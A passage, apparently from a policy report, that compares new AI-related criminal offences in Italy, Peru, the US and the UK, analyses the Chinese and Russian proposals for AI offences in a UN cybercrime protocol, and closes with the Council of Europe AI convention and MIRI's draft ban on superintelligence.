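Some reformers use the same treaties to argue for narrower laws. Andrej Petrovski of the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, wants legislatures to confine cybercrime laws to offenses such as fraud and malware, and cites the Budapest Convention's list of offenses as a guide. Metehan Durmaz of SMEX, a digital rights group that works on the Middle East, opposes much of the Hanoi Convention but calls its Articles 6 and 24 a "critical tool" against misuse because they tie the treaty to human rights obligations. Both comments appear in the International Forum for Democratic Studies collection, alongside warnings that the Hanoi Convention will make repression worse.

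Durmaz also admits that activists in the region have little chance of using legal protections at home. Standards help most where a court can enforce them against the government, and so far the useful standards have come mainly from human rights treaties. The ECOWAS court relied on two such treaties when it ruled against Nigeria's "cyberstalking" offence. The Budapest Convention's list of crimes does not include cyberstalking, but the judges would have found no rule in it against adding the offence.

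## AI offences in national law

A vague offence in a cybercrime law can apply to AI-made content without any change in its wording, because it usually punishes a message regardless of how the sender made it. Police in several countries have already used such offences in cases involving AI-made images and videos. Other governments are writing offences that mention AI, and these vary widely in how much otherwise lawful conduct they cover.

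### Old offences and AI-made images

In January 2026 prosecutors in Kenya charged Harrison Mumia, the president of Atheists in Kenya, over AI-generated images that showed President William Ruto as dead. Nairobi Leo (2026) reports that they accused him of posting the images through his own Instagram account and a Facebook account under another name. The charge was false publication, an offence under section 22 of the 2018 cybercrime act that does not require harm. Mumia pleaded not guilty. The court set bond at one million shillings, about $7,700, and ordered him to surrender his passport.

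On 6 March the Court of Appeal struck down section 22 and section 23, the act's other false-news offence. The judges called the two sections "akin to unguided missiles" and found that they covered satire, opinion and journalists' mistakes (Muthoni, 2026, *Court invalidates law giving police a blank cheque to hunt online liars*). A High Court judge had earlier upheld all 26 provisions that the Bloggers Association of Kenya and others had challenged. The association's *Section 22 and 23 Scrapped Off, What Next For Free Speech?* argues that the act never defined "false" or "misleading", so an official who disagreed with a post could call it a crime.

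Two of the court's arguments are weak. The judges doubted that anyone can reliably separate truth from lies, which would also be an argument against punishing fraud. They worried about people who forward a false statement without knowing it is false, although both sections required intent or knowledge. Their objection to the breadth of the offences doesn't depend on either argument.

Muthoni lists Mumia among the people who will benefit from the ruling. The ruling has already ended at least one other case. In June a magistrate dismissed the charges against Francis Lesilampa, a content creator accused of publishing a fabricated mobile-money message about a county governor. Lesilampa had faced up to ten years in prison, according to HapaKenya's *Scrapped sections of Cybercrime Law saves creator Francis Lesilampa from jail* (2026).

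Indonesian police have made arrests over at least two AI-made depictions of President Prabowo Subianto. In May 2025 they arrested an art student for a meme that showed Prabowo kissing his predecessor, Joko Widodo. Usman Hamid of Amnesty International called for her release and said the arrest criminalised free speech, according to the OECD's *Student Arrested for AI-Generated Prabowo-Jokowi Meme Prompts Amnesty Outcry* (2025).

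The second case, from August 2026, concerns an altered video of Prabowo, and accounts of it conflict. The OECD's *AI-Generated Manipulated Video of President Prabowo Leads to Arrest in Cimahi* (2026) mentions one man and charges of identity theft and spreading misinformation. EU SEE's *Suppression of criticism of government continues with arrest of two netizens* (2026) describes two men charged with incitement under the country's electronic information law. Liputan6's *Ini Motif Tiga Warga Cimahi Bikin Deepfake AI dan Ancam Prabowo* (2026) reports three arrests and says the suspects also threatened the president and wanted to make their accounts more popular. If they did threaten him, the police had a good reason to act that was unrelated to AI.

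In July 2026, police in the Indian state of Odisha arrested a 19-year-old over Instagram reels that combined AI-altered pictures of the state's chief minister with obscene language. Officers found the reels during "routine social media patrolling", according to Prokerala's *Odisha* (2026), and opened the case under the penal code and the Information Technology Act. Section 66A of that act has been void since 2015, so a lawful charge must rest on other sections.

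Thai officials see little need for a new law. In June 2026 the country's Anti-Fake News Centre warned people against using AI to give others exaggerated emotions in pictures. According to The Star's *Anti-Fake News Centre warns AI deepfake images breach Thai law* (2026), the Computer-Related Crime Act already allows up to three years in prison for publishing altered images that cause embarrassment. This offence could cover most political caricature, which is meant to embarrass someone.

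Older offences can also deal with serious deception. In New York, prosecutors charged a former City Council candidate with forgery over AI-made endorsements and news articles, according to ABC News' *New York City Council candidate is accused of forgery over AI-generated posts* (2026). In Singapore, a man faces up to ten years in prison over an AI image of a crocodile that led to the closure of a reservoir, according to TechRadar's *Singapore man faces 10 years in jail for creating AI crocodile image*. People could have relied on these fakes when voting or deciding whether a place was safe, whereas nobody needed to make a decision based on whether two Indonesian presidents had kissed.

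### Four kinds of AI offence

Some national laws make it a crime to share harmful synthetic content, use AI to commit another crime, make or possess certain AI tools, or develop or transfer AI in certain ways. The table compares four of these offences.

| Text | Conduct | Mental element | Harm required | Exceptions | Longest prison term | Must AI be involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Article 612-quater | Sharing deceptive images, video or voices without the person's consent | Intent, including intent to cause the harm | "Unjust harm" to a person | None listed | Five years | Yes, as EU law defines it |
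| US, TAKE IT DOWN Act | Publishing a realistic intimate fake of an adult without consent | Knowing publication | Intended or actual harm | Several, including science, education and police work | Two years | No |
| Peru, addition to the cybercrime law | Any offence under that law | As for the underlying offence | As for the underlying offence | As for the underlying offence | Up to a third above the usual maximum | AI or "similar or analogous" technology |
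| Italy, draft offence on AI safety | Failing to take required safety measures for high-risk AI | Intent or negligence | Concrete danger to life, safety or state security | None in parliament's instructions | Ten years | Yes |

### Harmful synthetic content

Italy's offence has been in force since 10 October 2025. Under Law 132, published in the country's official journal, the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2025), it covers content that has been falsified or altered with an AI system and is likely to deceive people about whether it is genuine. The government presented the offence as stronger protection for personal self-determination.

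The deception requirement protects satire that viewers recognise as satire. The criminal law scholar Lorenzo Picotti, in *I contenuti penali della legge sull'intelligenza artificiale*, considers this requirement the main limit on the offence, and argues that courts should judge whether content is deceptive by the ordinary discernment of the people who receive it. A cartoonish video of a minister riding a pig would therefore not be an offence, but a realistic video of the same minister admitting to a bribe might be, even if its maker meant it as a joke.

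"Unjust harm" is a much weaker limit. Picotti argues that it must be read broadly, to cover more than financial loss. If damage to a reputation is enough, a politician could bring a complaint over almost any convincing fake. The maker must have intended the harm. This protects someone who misjudges a joke, but political satirists often want to damage a minister's standing.

Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim before they can act on the offence, but they can start a case themselves if the target is a public authority and the reason is its official functions. Picotti points out that this extends an offence against the "person" to public bodies, and leaves it unclear whether any individual must have suffered harm. Pakistan's 2022 ordinance on false information also protected institutions. Italy's courts are far more independent than Pakistan's, but another country could copy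 the Italian text without having courts as independent as Italy's.

A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to punish a narrower set of fakes, those that appear to show a person in sexually explicit acts. It covers making and then publishing such material where this is likely to cause serious harm. Italy's offence covers much more political speech than EU law requires, but it may miss some of the sexual fakes the directive targets because it applies only where harm has occurred. Picotti warns that it may therefore not fully implement the directive.

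The U.S. Congress limited the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) to intimate images. The act defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered by technology, that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real one. Publishing one is an offence only if the person shown did not consent to its publication. The act excludes images of what the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting, and images of matters of public concern. For an adult victim, the prosecutor must also prove that the publication harmed the person or that the publisher meant it to.

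For images of children, the act replaces the harm requirement with an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum sentence is three years. The act also punishes threats to publish, so it covers blackmailers who never carry out the threat.

"Harm" includes psychological, financial and reputational harm, so it is almost as broad as the Italian term. But its breadth causes fewer problems here because the other elements of the offence are narrow, as with "annoyance" in India's Penal Code.

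President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. Senator Cory Booker had held it up the year before over vague language and overbroad criminal penalties, and negotiated modest changes. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that Congress then passed it with minimal debate despite serious First Amendment concerns. These concerns are more convincing for the act's takedown rule than for its criminal provisions. The rule gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request. A platform is not liable for removing lawful material in good faith, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against it for failing to comply, so it has a strong incentive to remove material before checking whether it is lawful.

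Federal prosecutors have so far used the criminal offence in the kind of case Congress had in mind. In May 2026 they charged two apparently unconnected men with making AI nudes of female celebrities that drew millions of views, according to Fortune's *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (2026). These were among the first prosecutions, so there is little evidence yet of how courts will read "public concern".

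The penalties also affect cooperation between states. Italy's five-year maximum would make its offence a serious crime under the Hanoi Convention, so other parties would have to help Italy with electronic evidence. The American offence, with its maximum of two or three years, would not qualify.

### A heavier sentence for using AI

Peru took a different approach in April 2025 with Congreso de la República's *Ley 32314* (2025), which mostly adds the use of AI to existing crimes instead of creating new ones. One of the bills on the subject, Congreso de la República's *Ley que modifica el Código Penal*, proposed changing only the general list of aggravating circumstances and the article on fraud. The adopted law amends the cybercrime law and eleven articles of the penal code, including those on defamation and copyright.

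The new fraud clause is the best part. Congreso de la República's *Predictamen de PL 040972022 CR y otros* (2026) quotes it as covering fraud that manipulates another person's voice, image or body movements with AI "or analogous technologies" and causes harm. It would cover a caller who clones a daughter's voice to ask her father for money. The clause describes the manipulation that makes this worse than an ordinary lie, since the father has good reason to trust a voice he knows.

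The addition to the cybercrime law raises the prison term by up to a third above the legal maximum if the offender used AI or "similar or analogous" technology, according to the law firm Osterling's *Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial será agravante en la comisión de delitos* (2025). The increase applies whether or not the AI made the crime more harmful or harder to stop. A hacker who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar in a ransom note could get a longer prison term than one who writes the same note without AI.

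Raising the maximum sentence by a third when a crime involves AI can also change how other countries must respond. A cybercrime with a three-year maximum becomes punishable by four years, the Hanoi Convention's threshold for a serious crime. The treaty's definition depends on the penalty for the conduct, which is four years when AI is used, though lawyers could dispute whether the basic or the increased maximum counts.

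In *Criminalidad en tiempos de ChatGPT*, Giacomo Sanguineti asks whether the Peruvian law's extra punishment is necessary and whether the authorities have the capacity to apply it. Outside fraud, the extra punishment is hard to justify as necessary. A defamatory statement does no more harm because software helped to write it, and courts can already consider the seriousness of a crime when sentencing.

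Adding AI to the copyright articles could expose satirists to longer sentences for infringing copyright with AI, because AI satire often starts from broadcast footage and governments have used copyright against satire before. In South Korea, the state broadcaster KTV filed a criminal copyright complaint against a musician over a satirical video about President Yoon Suk Yeol, after charges of defamation and insult proved unavailable. Open Net Korea's *Copyright Law Should Not Be Used to Criminalize Political Satire* describes this as part of a recurring pattern.

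Italy's general aggravating circumstance is more carefully drafted. The first draft applied whenever someone used AI to commit a crime. Parliament then added conditions, and prosecutors must now show that the AI was an insidious means, that it hindered the victim's or the authorities' defence, or that it made the consequences worse. The circumstance can increase the sentence by up to a third. Picotti expects these conditions to be hard to prove and to overlap with elements of crimes such as fraud, which already requires deception. The difficulty of proof is acceptable because, without the conditions, the rule would increase sentences merely because the offender used AI.

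Italy left the conditions out for three crimes, including market manipulation using AI. That crime carries two to seven years in prison, while the ordinary offence carries two to twelve, so a defendant could argue that using AI entitles him to a lower maximum sentence.

### Making or possessing a tool

In February 2025 the British government introduced a Crime and Policing Bill with an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate sexual images of children. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Existing law banned sharing the images but did not clearly cover the models that produce them.

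The scope of such an offence depends on the word "designed". A model that somebody has trained further on abuse images is designed for abuse, but a general image generator that somebody might misuse is not. The Budapest Convention's drafters chose the word "primarily" to keep its offence on hacking tools narrow in the same way. The British offence is also easier to defend than a ban on tools for "harmful content" would be, because it refers to a type of image that the law already defines and that almost nobody has a legitimate reason to make.

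Safety testing is the exception, because a company can only find out whether its model can produce such images by trying, and it may create illegal material if the model does produce them. In November 2025 the government responded by proposing to let approved developers and child-protection organisations run these tests. The proposal would protect approved testers but leave independent researchers in the same position as under the hacking offences, where liability depends on whether they have permission.

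### Developing and transferring AI

Italy's law also required the government to write further offences within twelve months. These are to punish people who, even through negligence, fail to adopt or update safety measures when producing, distributing or professionally using AI systems, if the failure causes a concrete danger to life, public or individual safety, or the security of the state.

Italy's government sent parliament a draft legislative decree, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (Senato della Repubblica, 2026), on 24 June 2026. The proposed Article 437-bis would set prison terms of up to ten years for failing to take the required technical measures to prevent high-risk AI systems from malfunctioning. It would cover every stage from design and training to professional use.

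A negligence offence could close the gap exposed by the Claude break-ins, where nobody intended the access, although a model used in a security exercise may not count as high-risk. The requirement of concrete danger protects a company that merely fills in a form badly, since that endangers nobody. The duty itself is the weak point, because an engineer can only know what the offence forbids by finding out which measures other rules require, and those rules will change more often than the penal code. Picotti criticises parliament for giving the government no clear criteria, and thinks the whole law relies too much on new crimes and longer sentences when criminal law should be a last resort.

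A smaller Italian offence concerns the data used to train AI. It punishes people who copy or extract text or data from online works in breach of the copyright rules on data mining, "also" by means of AI systems. The word "also" means that the offence can be committed without AI. The penalty is a fine of €51 to €2,065, which Picotti calls laughable given the interests at stake. That amount is trivial for an AI company, though more significant for an individual such as a doctoral student.

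In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 to separate American AI from China's. It would ban the import of AI technology developed in China, the export of American AI technology to China, and AI research by Americans there. Wilful violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The wording is fairly clear, but the bill is overbroad because an offence requires neither harm nor a dangerous system. Many of the best openly released models are Chinese, and downloading one could count as an import.

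### What counts as AI

Italy's AI offences use the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, which is an automated system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after release, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Picotti accepts that this definition is very broad but defends it because it describes what the system does, whereas the Budapest Convention's "computer system" refers to a device that runs a program.

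Such a definition will cover some software that few people think of as intelligent. This matters little in an offence like Article 612-quater, which depends mainly on deception and harm, but it matters much more where the use of AI is itself the reason for a longer sentence. Peru's reference to "similar or analogous" technologies makes the boundary even less clear, because a judge has to decide what a technology must have in common with AI to be analogous to it.

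The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers AI, other software and "any other computer-generated or technological means", so a prosecutor never has to prove which program made the image. That could be a considerable advantage. In January 2026 a Kenyan court acquitted Nuru Okanga of incitement over a video with remarks that police considered a threat to President Ruto. According to Nation's *Diehard Raila supporter Nuru Okanga freed as court faults police investigations* (2026), the investigating officer admitted that he was not qualified to say whether the video was authentic or AI-generated. If an offence were limited to AI, that admission alone could defeat the prosecution of a person who had made a cruel fake.

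### Three test cases

Suppose a comedian uses AI to make a video of a minister apologising for a failed policy. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not apply, because the video is not intimate. In Italy, whether it is a crime depends on how real it looks. A sung apology is probably safe, but a sober one at a lectern could deceive people, and prosecutors could open a case without a complaint from the minister. A caption saying "satire" would help the comedian, though other users may cut it off when they share the video. Peru's law does not make the video a crime, but if a court found it defamatory, the use of AI could count against the comedian at sentencing.

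A researcher who collects sexual deepfakes of adults to train a program that detects them would not break the American act by keeping the images, because the act punishes publication. If she shares them with colleagues online, she can rely on the exception for good-faith disclosure for a scientific purpose. Italy's offence covers sharing such images and has no research exception. She should still be acquitted because she did not intend to harm anyone, but she might first have to explain that to a prosecutor. She could also be fined if she copied protected material in breach of the data-mining rules. If she built the detector on a Chinese model, that might be her greatest risk under Hawley's bill.

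The third case is a man selling a used car who removes a dent from the photograph with his phone's built-in editor. This deceives the buyer, and ordinary fraud law can deal with it. Italy's general increase should not apply unless the AI made the deception more insidious or its effects worse. Peru's special fraud clause does not apply either, because he has not manipulated a person's voice or image, but his use of AI could still count against him under the general list of aggravating circumstances. Another seller who hides the same dent with a manual brush tool causes the same loss but avoids the increase, and both sellers may not know which of the phone's tools use AI.

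## The AI offences proposed for a UN protocol

Italy, Peru and the United States created their AI offences in domestic law, and no other country has to copy them. A supplementary protocol to the Hanoi Convention could require every state that joined to criminalise the conduct it lists. China and Russia have already proposed AI offences for the protocol.

### The mandate

The committee that negotiated the convention will also negotiate the protocol. According to UNODC, the UN office that serves as its secretariat, the General Assembly asked for a draft "addressing, inter alia, additional criminal offences as appropriate" in resolution 79/243, which adopted the convention in December 2024. Under this wording, governments could argue that no new offence is appropriate, or that the protocol should be about something else, since "inter alia" means "among other things". The *GNI Submission to the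 European Union’s call for evidence*, from the Global Network Initiative, a forum of technology companies and rights groups, urges negotiators to use the protocol to strengthen the convention's safeguards.

Russia sees the protocol as part of the original bargain. In August 2024 the Russian delegation (2024) recalled that when it asked for more offences, Western delegations told it an additional protocol could include them.

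The resolution provides for two negotiating sessions. The first should run from 18 to 29 January 2027, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Draft EU submission in view of the formal session* (2026), but the committee may spend much of it on other business. In January 2026 governments failed to agree on rules of procedure for the Conference of the States Parties, the body that will oversee the treaty. They disagreed mainly about outside organisations. Anjum and Abdalla describe proposals that would restrict when these organisations can speak and whether they can name specific countries. Under a ban on naming countries, a press freedom group could not tell the conference how Tunisia had used its false-news article.

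The committee's chair, the Brazilian diplomat Eduardo Paes Saboia, closed that session by telling delegates they would have to keep working on the rules, according to a United Nations transcript. Global Initiative, which researches organised crime, concluded that the protocol would have to wait until the rules were finished. Russia still expects the protocol talks to begin in January.

### How a protocol would become binding

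Even a finished draft could not become a treaty quickly. Antipov (2026) points out in *Нейросети и игровые чаты под прицелом ООН* that, under Article 62, the Conference can consider a protocol only once the convention has at least 60 parties. Only three states have ratified it so far. The Conference must try to reach consensus, but as a last resort it can adopt a protocol by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting.

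Only parties vote at the Conference, so it matters which governments ratify first. If 60 parties voted, 21 could block a protocol. The 27 members of the European Union could then stop a broad AI offence on their own, if all of them had joined by the time of the vote. Rights groups asked governments not to sign the convention, but a government that stays out also gives up its vote on the protocol.

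Under Article 61, a protocol binds only the convention's parties that choose to join it, so a state outvoted on an AI offence could stay out of the protocol and remain in the convention. The states that joined could owe each other more help than they do now. The convention's extradition article currently covers only the convention's own eleven offences, but the protocols to the UN's organised crime convention treat their offences as offences under the main treaty. If this protocol did the same, its members could request extradition for its AI offences.

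Staying out would not stop the wording from spreading. The Arab League's 2004 model law was not binding, yet parts of it reappeared in five national laws. A government that wants an offence of AI falsehood could copy one from a UN draft long before the sixtieth ratification.

### China's false-information offence

Anjum and Abdalla describe China's submission as including offences involving terrorism, extortion, prohibited goods, online gambling and intellectual property. Its AI offence is intentionally disseminating false information using AI, and they mention no requirement of harm. The offence China proposed in 2023, which did not depend on AI, did require that the information could result in serious social disorder.

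The intent requirement is weaker than it seems, because it could apply to the spreading or to the falsity. A pensioner who believes a false AI-written article about a burst dam and forwards it has spread it intentionally, even though she didn't know it was false. Even Pakistan's section 26A would cover her only if she knew or had reason to believe the information was false. China's offence would protect her only if it had a similar condition.

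"Using AI" is just as uncertain. It could mean that AI made the content or that AI helped to distribute it. If it includes distribution, almost every post on a social network would count, because these networks use AI to decide which posts each user sees. Even if it covers only making the content, the offence would include a leaflet whose author asked a chatbot to correct the spelling, as well as a fabricated video of a massacre.

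The hardest word is "false", since Anjum and Abdalla mention no definition of it. Unless the protocol defined it, each state would decide what counts as false, and some courts could treat the official account as the truth, as they could under China's 2023 proposal. The offence would be vague for people trying to obey it, and also overbroad if it did not require harm.

### Liability for service providers

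China also proposes that companies providing advertising, technical support or payment services could be liable if they "knew or should have known" that someone was using those services for criminal activity. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so it covers a company that did not know what its customer was doing but would have found out with reasonable care.

The Budapest Convention is much stricter about this. It requires states to punish people who help with an offence only if they intend it to be committed. Its official commentary adds that service providers without criminal intent are not liable and need not monitor content to protect themselves.

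China's own criminal law is the best clue to its purpose. Since 2015, Article 287-2 has made it a crime to supply technical support, advertising or payment services to people one knows are using information networks to commit crimes, if the circumstances are serious. The proposal names the same services, which suggests that China wants other countries to act against the businesses that keep online scams and gambling running. But Article 287-2 requires knowledge, so the proposed standard would be looser.

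There is a reasonable case for liability in fraud. A payment company that receives hundreds of complaints about one merchant and keeps processing the money should not escape liability just because nobody there read them. Many legal systems already treat deliberate blindness as knowledge in such cases.

The standard becomes dangerous when the underlying crime is speech. Suppose an exiled news site uses AI to translate its articles and collects donations through a payment company. A ministry writes to the company that one of the articles is false. The company cannot check the story, but after receiving the letter it would struggle to argue that it had no reason to suspect a crime. Closing the account is cheaper than fighting a case, so the site could lose its income without any court deciding whether the article was true. Non-criminal liability, such as a civil fine, could have the same effect.

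### Russia's AI offence and catch-all

Russia presented its draft in June 2026 at a session of the UN's crime commission. The draft covers terrorism, extremism, public disorder, trafficking and speech about history, as well as AI. Two reports from РАПСИ, a Russian legal news agency, differ on an important word when describing the AI offence. *Постпред РФ при ООН призвал принять протокол к Конвенции по киберпреступности* (2026) describes the use of AI for criminal purposes, while *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026), published in November, describes its use for unlawful purposes.

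If the purpose has to be criminal, the offence mostly duplicates existing law. Someone who uses AI to plan a robbery is already preparing a crime, and the offence would add a second charge. If an unlawful purpose is enough, the offence could turn minor violations into crimes. In Russia, for example, a first act of "discrediting" the armed forces is an administrative offence, punishable by a fine. A person who used AI to draw a mocking picture of a general could have an unlawful purpose without committing any other crime. On either reading, national law would decide which purposes count, so two countries could both implement the offence faithfully and punish very different conduct.

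РАПСИ's *Генпрокуратура предложила расширить в конвенции ООН перечень киберпреступлений* (2026) reports that Sergei Plokhov, an official of Russia's Prosecutor General's Office, wants the protocol to define "artificial intelligence" and "AI technologies". These definitions would help courts decide whether a photo filter counts as AI. But the offence depends on the person's purpose, and defining the technology would not clarify what counts as an unlawful purpose.

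The catch-all clause concerns other unlawful acts that are committed intentionally through computer systems and cause substantial harm. According to Anjum and Abdalla, it would "preserve" the criminalisation of such acts, which may mean that it allows but does not require states to punish them. States can already punish them, because the convention sets only a minimum.

Governments could still cite a permission of this kind as UN approval for their added offences, much as Tunisia presents its decree as support for international agreements. If the protocol counted these acts among its own offences, they could also become grounds for extradition. Each state could then add to the list of extraditable crimes by passing a domestic law.

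The clause has more qualifiers than either country's AI offence, but they do little to narrow it. "Unlawful" only refers back to national law. "Substantial harm" would be a useful limit if it covered only harm to a person's life, body or property. If harm to the state's reputation counts, a journalist who publishes a leaked document about corruption could meet every condition.

| Proposal | Reported qualifiers | What national law would decide, unless the protocol did |
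|---|---|---|
| China: false information spread with AI | The spreading is intentional | What is false, and what counts as using AI |
| China: liability of service providers | The provider knew or should have known | Which activity is criminal, how much checking is reasonable, and the type of penalty |
| Russia: use of AI for criminal or unlawful purposes | A criminal or unlawful purpose | Which purposes count, and what AI is |
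| Russia: other acts through computer systems | Intent, unlawfulness, substantial harm | Which acts are unlawful, and whose harm counts |

### Russia's reasons

Grigory Lukyantsev, who heads the Russian foreign ministry's department for human rights cooperation, defends the protocol mainly as protection for young people. He says they are increasingly involved in "so-called traditional crimes" committed online, and that recruiters look for them on social networks and gaming platforms. He says their right to safe development depends on protection from harmful information. He also expects the convention to remove the "grey zones" in which international criminal groups hide. Vasily Nebenzya, Russia's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that joint action is needed against terrorists' use of AI, drones and digital money.

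Online recruitment of teenagers for violence is a problem in many countries, and police often need evidence from abroad to stop it. But the convention already provides for help with electronic evidence of any serious crime, and recruitment for terrorism will usually meet the four-year threshold. Russia would therefore have to show what a new offence adds.

Lukyantsev's argument about AI suggests a different aim. He warned that people can influence search algorithms and chatbot answers to promote convenient interpretations of events and steer public opinion. Doing this covertly could mislead people, but historians, campaigners and governments also write web pages hoping that search engines and chatbots will repeat their interpretation. An offence designed to stop manipulation would have to distinguish it from ordinary persuasion, and the phrase "unlawful purposes" does not.

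### The other governments

Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions* covers the first submissions, including those from the United States, Brazil, Nigeria and Ecuador. Anjum and Abdalla describe the later ones from Europe and New Zealand.

| Government | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | The talks are premature because the convention is not in force and nobody has tested it. States should first decide whether they need a protocol |
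| European Union | States should assess needs and gaps on the evidence. Any new offence should be clearly defined and narrowly focused on cyber-specific conduct |
| United Kingdom | States should ask whether the convention is insufficient, and whether other international agreements also leave a genuine gap |
| Norway | No new offence where computers do not materially change the nature, scale or impact of the conduct, or where existing agreements already deal with it |
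| New Zealand | A new technology or criminal threat does not by itself justify new treaty obligations |
| Brazil | Supports the process and has raised online violence against women and children, but opposes offences that lack enough international agreement |
| Nigeria | Broadly supports the process, with a limited scope and attention to safeguards |
| Ecuador | Supports a protocol on emerging offences, digital evidence and cooperation with companies, with provisions on proportionality and human rights |

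The American objection is sound for now, since there is no record of what the convention can do. But it concerns timing, so it will no longer hold once the convention is in operation. The United States has not signed the convention, and unless it joins, it will have no vote when the Conference considers a protocol.

The British position has become a little more open. In 2024 the UK considered a protocol "not necessary at this point", because the negotiations had shown no consensus on additional offences. Under its current test, some offence could qualify. Norway's test is the most demanding for AI. One person can now use AI to run thousands of convincing scam conversations at once, but under Norway's approach that increase in scale would not justify a new offence if an existing one already covered the scam.

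The parties to the Budapest Convention planned to study the problem before deciding what to add. The Council of Europe's *Working group on artificial intelligence (DRAFT) Terms of Reference* (2024) gave a group of experts until June 2026 to examine how AI, cybercrime and electronic evidence are connected and to recommend further action. The UN committee has received draft offences but has no comparable study of its own.

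### Do existing offences already cover AI?

Opponents of new offences argue that the convention's technology-neutral articles already cover crimes committed with AI. This argument is stronger for some crimes than for others. Anjum and Abdalla conclude that governments should identify conduct that existing law does not adequately address before proposing an offence.

The argument that existing offences already cover crimes committed with AI works best for fraud. Suppose a caller clones a daughter's voice and persuades her father to transfer money for an invented emergency. The Hanoi Convention's fraud article includes deception about facts, through an information system, that makes people do something they otherwise would not. The caller has deceived the father about who is speaking, caused him a loss and meant to profit from it, so the article covers every step. The Hanoi Convention is clearer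 on this than the Budapest Convention, whose fraud article refers only to manipulating data or interfering with a system. If the father hangs up, he loses nothing, and the Hanoi Convention lets each state decide whether to punish the attempt. The same gap exists when a caller imitates the daughter without software, so an AI offence would be an odd way to fill it.

The argument is also strong for child sexual abuse material, though less complete. The Council of Europe concluded in 2026 that its conventions cover AI-generated material. The Budapest Convention's definition supports this because it includes "realistic images" of a minor, and the official commentary of 2001 mentions altered photographs and images generated entirely by computer. However, a state can opt out of that part of the definition. The Hanoi Convention also covers images of children who do not exist, unless a state limits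 its offence to existing people. Even with that limit, an AI-altered picture of a real child should count.

Any remaining gap for images of invented children is therefore deliberate. Negotiators knew that some governments would not punish pictures in which no real child appears, and they accepted an exception to keep those governments in the treaty. Russia and China could not remove the exception simply by adding a general AI offence, because governments disagree about whether such pictures should be criminal.

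In both the Budapest and UN conventions, the offence on hacking tools applies only to tools for the hacking offences, so neither convention requires states to ban an AI model trained to produce abuse images. The Budapest drafters could hardly have foreseen such a model in 2001. The UN negotiators copied the offence with few changes in 2024, when such models already existed, so the gap in their convention looks more like an oversight.

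The gap is clearer for sexual images of adults, because the Hanoi Convention's article on intimate images protects private recordings and probably misses AI fakes based on ordinary photographs. The article's language is less technology-neutral than the rest of the treaty. The gap may well be accidental, since a fake does much the same harm to the person shown as a real recording. Under the British test, this is probably the best candidate for a new offence, because the convention is insufficient and the EU rules that require member states to punish such fakes do not bind most of the world. It also fits Brazil's concern about violence against women. Neither the Chinese offence nor the Russian one is aimed at these fakes. China's would cover them only as false information, and might miss a fake that its maker labels as AI.

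False political content is largely outside the convention, and this gap is clearly deliberate. Making a realistic fake recording of a prime minister announcing a surrender involves no attack on a computer system and no loss of property. The forgery article applies only if the maker wants others to treat the data as authentic for legal purposes, which might cover a forged court order but not a speech. Breaking into a broadcaster's account to publish the recording would be illegal access, but the recording itself would not be an offence. In 2023, negotiators considered an offence of spreading false information, but they left it out of the treaty. AI was already producing convincing fakes when they finished in August 2024.

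China can reasonably argue that fakes have since become cheaper, better and easier to spread. That could justify reopening the question for a specific deception, such as a cloned voice that tells voters their polling station has moved. But the objection that kept the earlier offence out was about who decides what is false, and it still applies. Better fakes make that harder for courts to decide, and a government that controls its courts would still decide in its own favour.

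## Bans on AI development in proposed AI treaties

China and Russia want a UN protocol to include AI offences that would punish people for how they use AI. Other proposals would ban building the most powerful systems, whatever the builder intended to do with them. These proposed bans exist only in draft, and the first binding AI treaty negotiated by states is much milder.

### The Framework Convention

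The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The Council's 46 members negotiated the text with the EU and 11 other countries, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. Parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must manage the risks of AI systems, offer remedies to people whose rights those systems violate, and provide for oversight.

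The convention contains no criminal offences and doesn't require states to create any. Each party must consider whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but decides for itself. Research on systems not yet available for use is largely exempt. A state can apply the convention's duties to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine said it would when it signed in May 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Such freedom would be risky in a criminal treaty, but because this one creates no crimes, the main danger is that governments will do too little.

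The EU ratified the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), and Albania became the 21st signatory a month later. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members, and the EU is not a member. It had not taken effect by June, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

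### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, expects catastrophe if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. Its staff published the fullest draft of a ban in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose fifteen articles under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. The draft has three main prohibitions:

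- Nobody may develop or deploy artificial superintelligence (ASI), defined as AI with enough superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".
- Nobody may train a new AI system with more than 10²⁴ operations, the individual calculations that computer chips perform. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
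- Nobody may carry out prohibited research, such as work on much better training methods.

The draft leaves punishment to national law. Each state must empower an agency to penalise people and organisations for restricted research, and the penalties must be proportionate but strong enough to deter. The draft does not specify whether they must be criminal, though the commentary mentions fines and imprisonment under American nuclear secrecy law as a precedent. The draft also does not require knowledge or intent on the researcher's part.

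A drafting error adds to the risk. The draft divides restricted research into prohibited work and "controlled" work, which states must monitor but may allow. The article on penalties covers both, so a state that followed it literally would punish work that another article permits.

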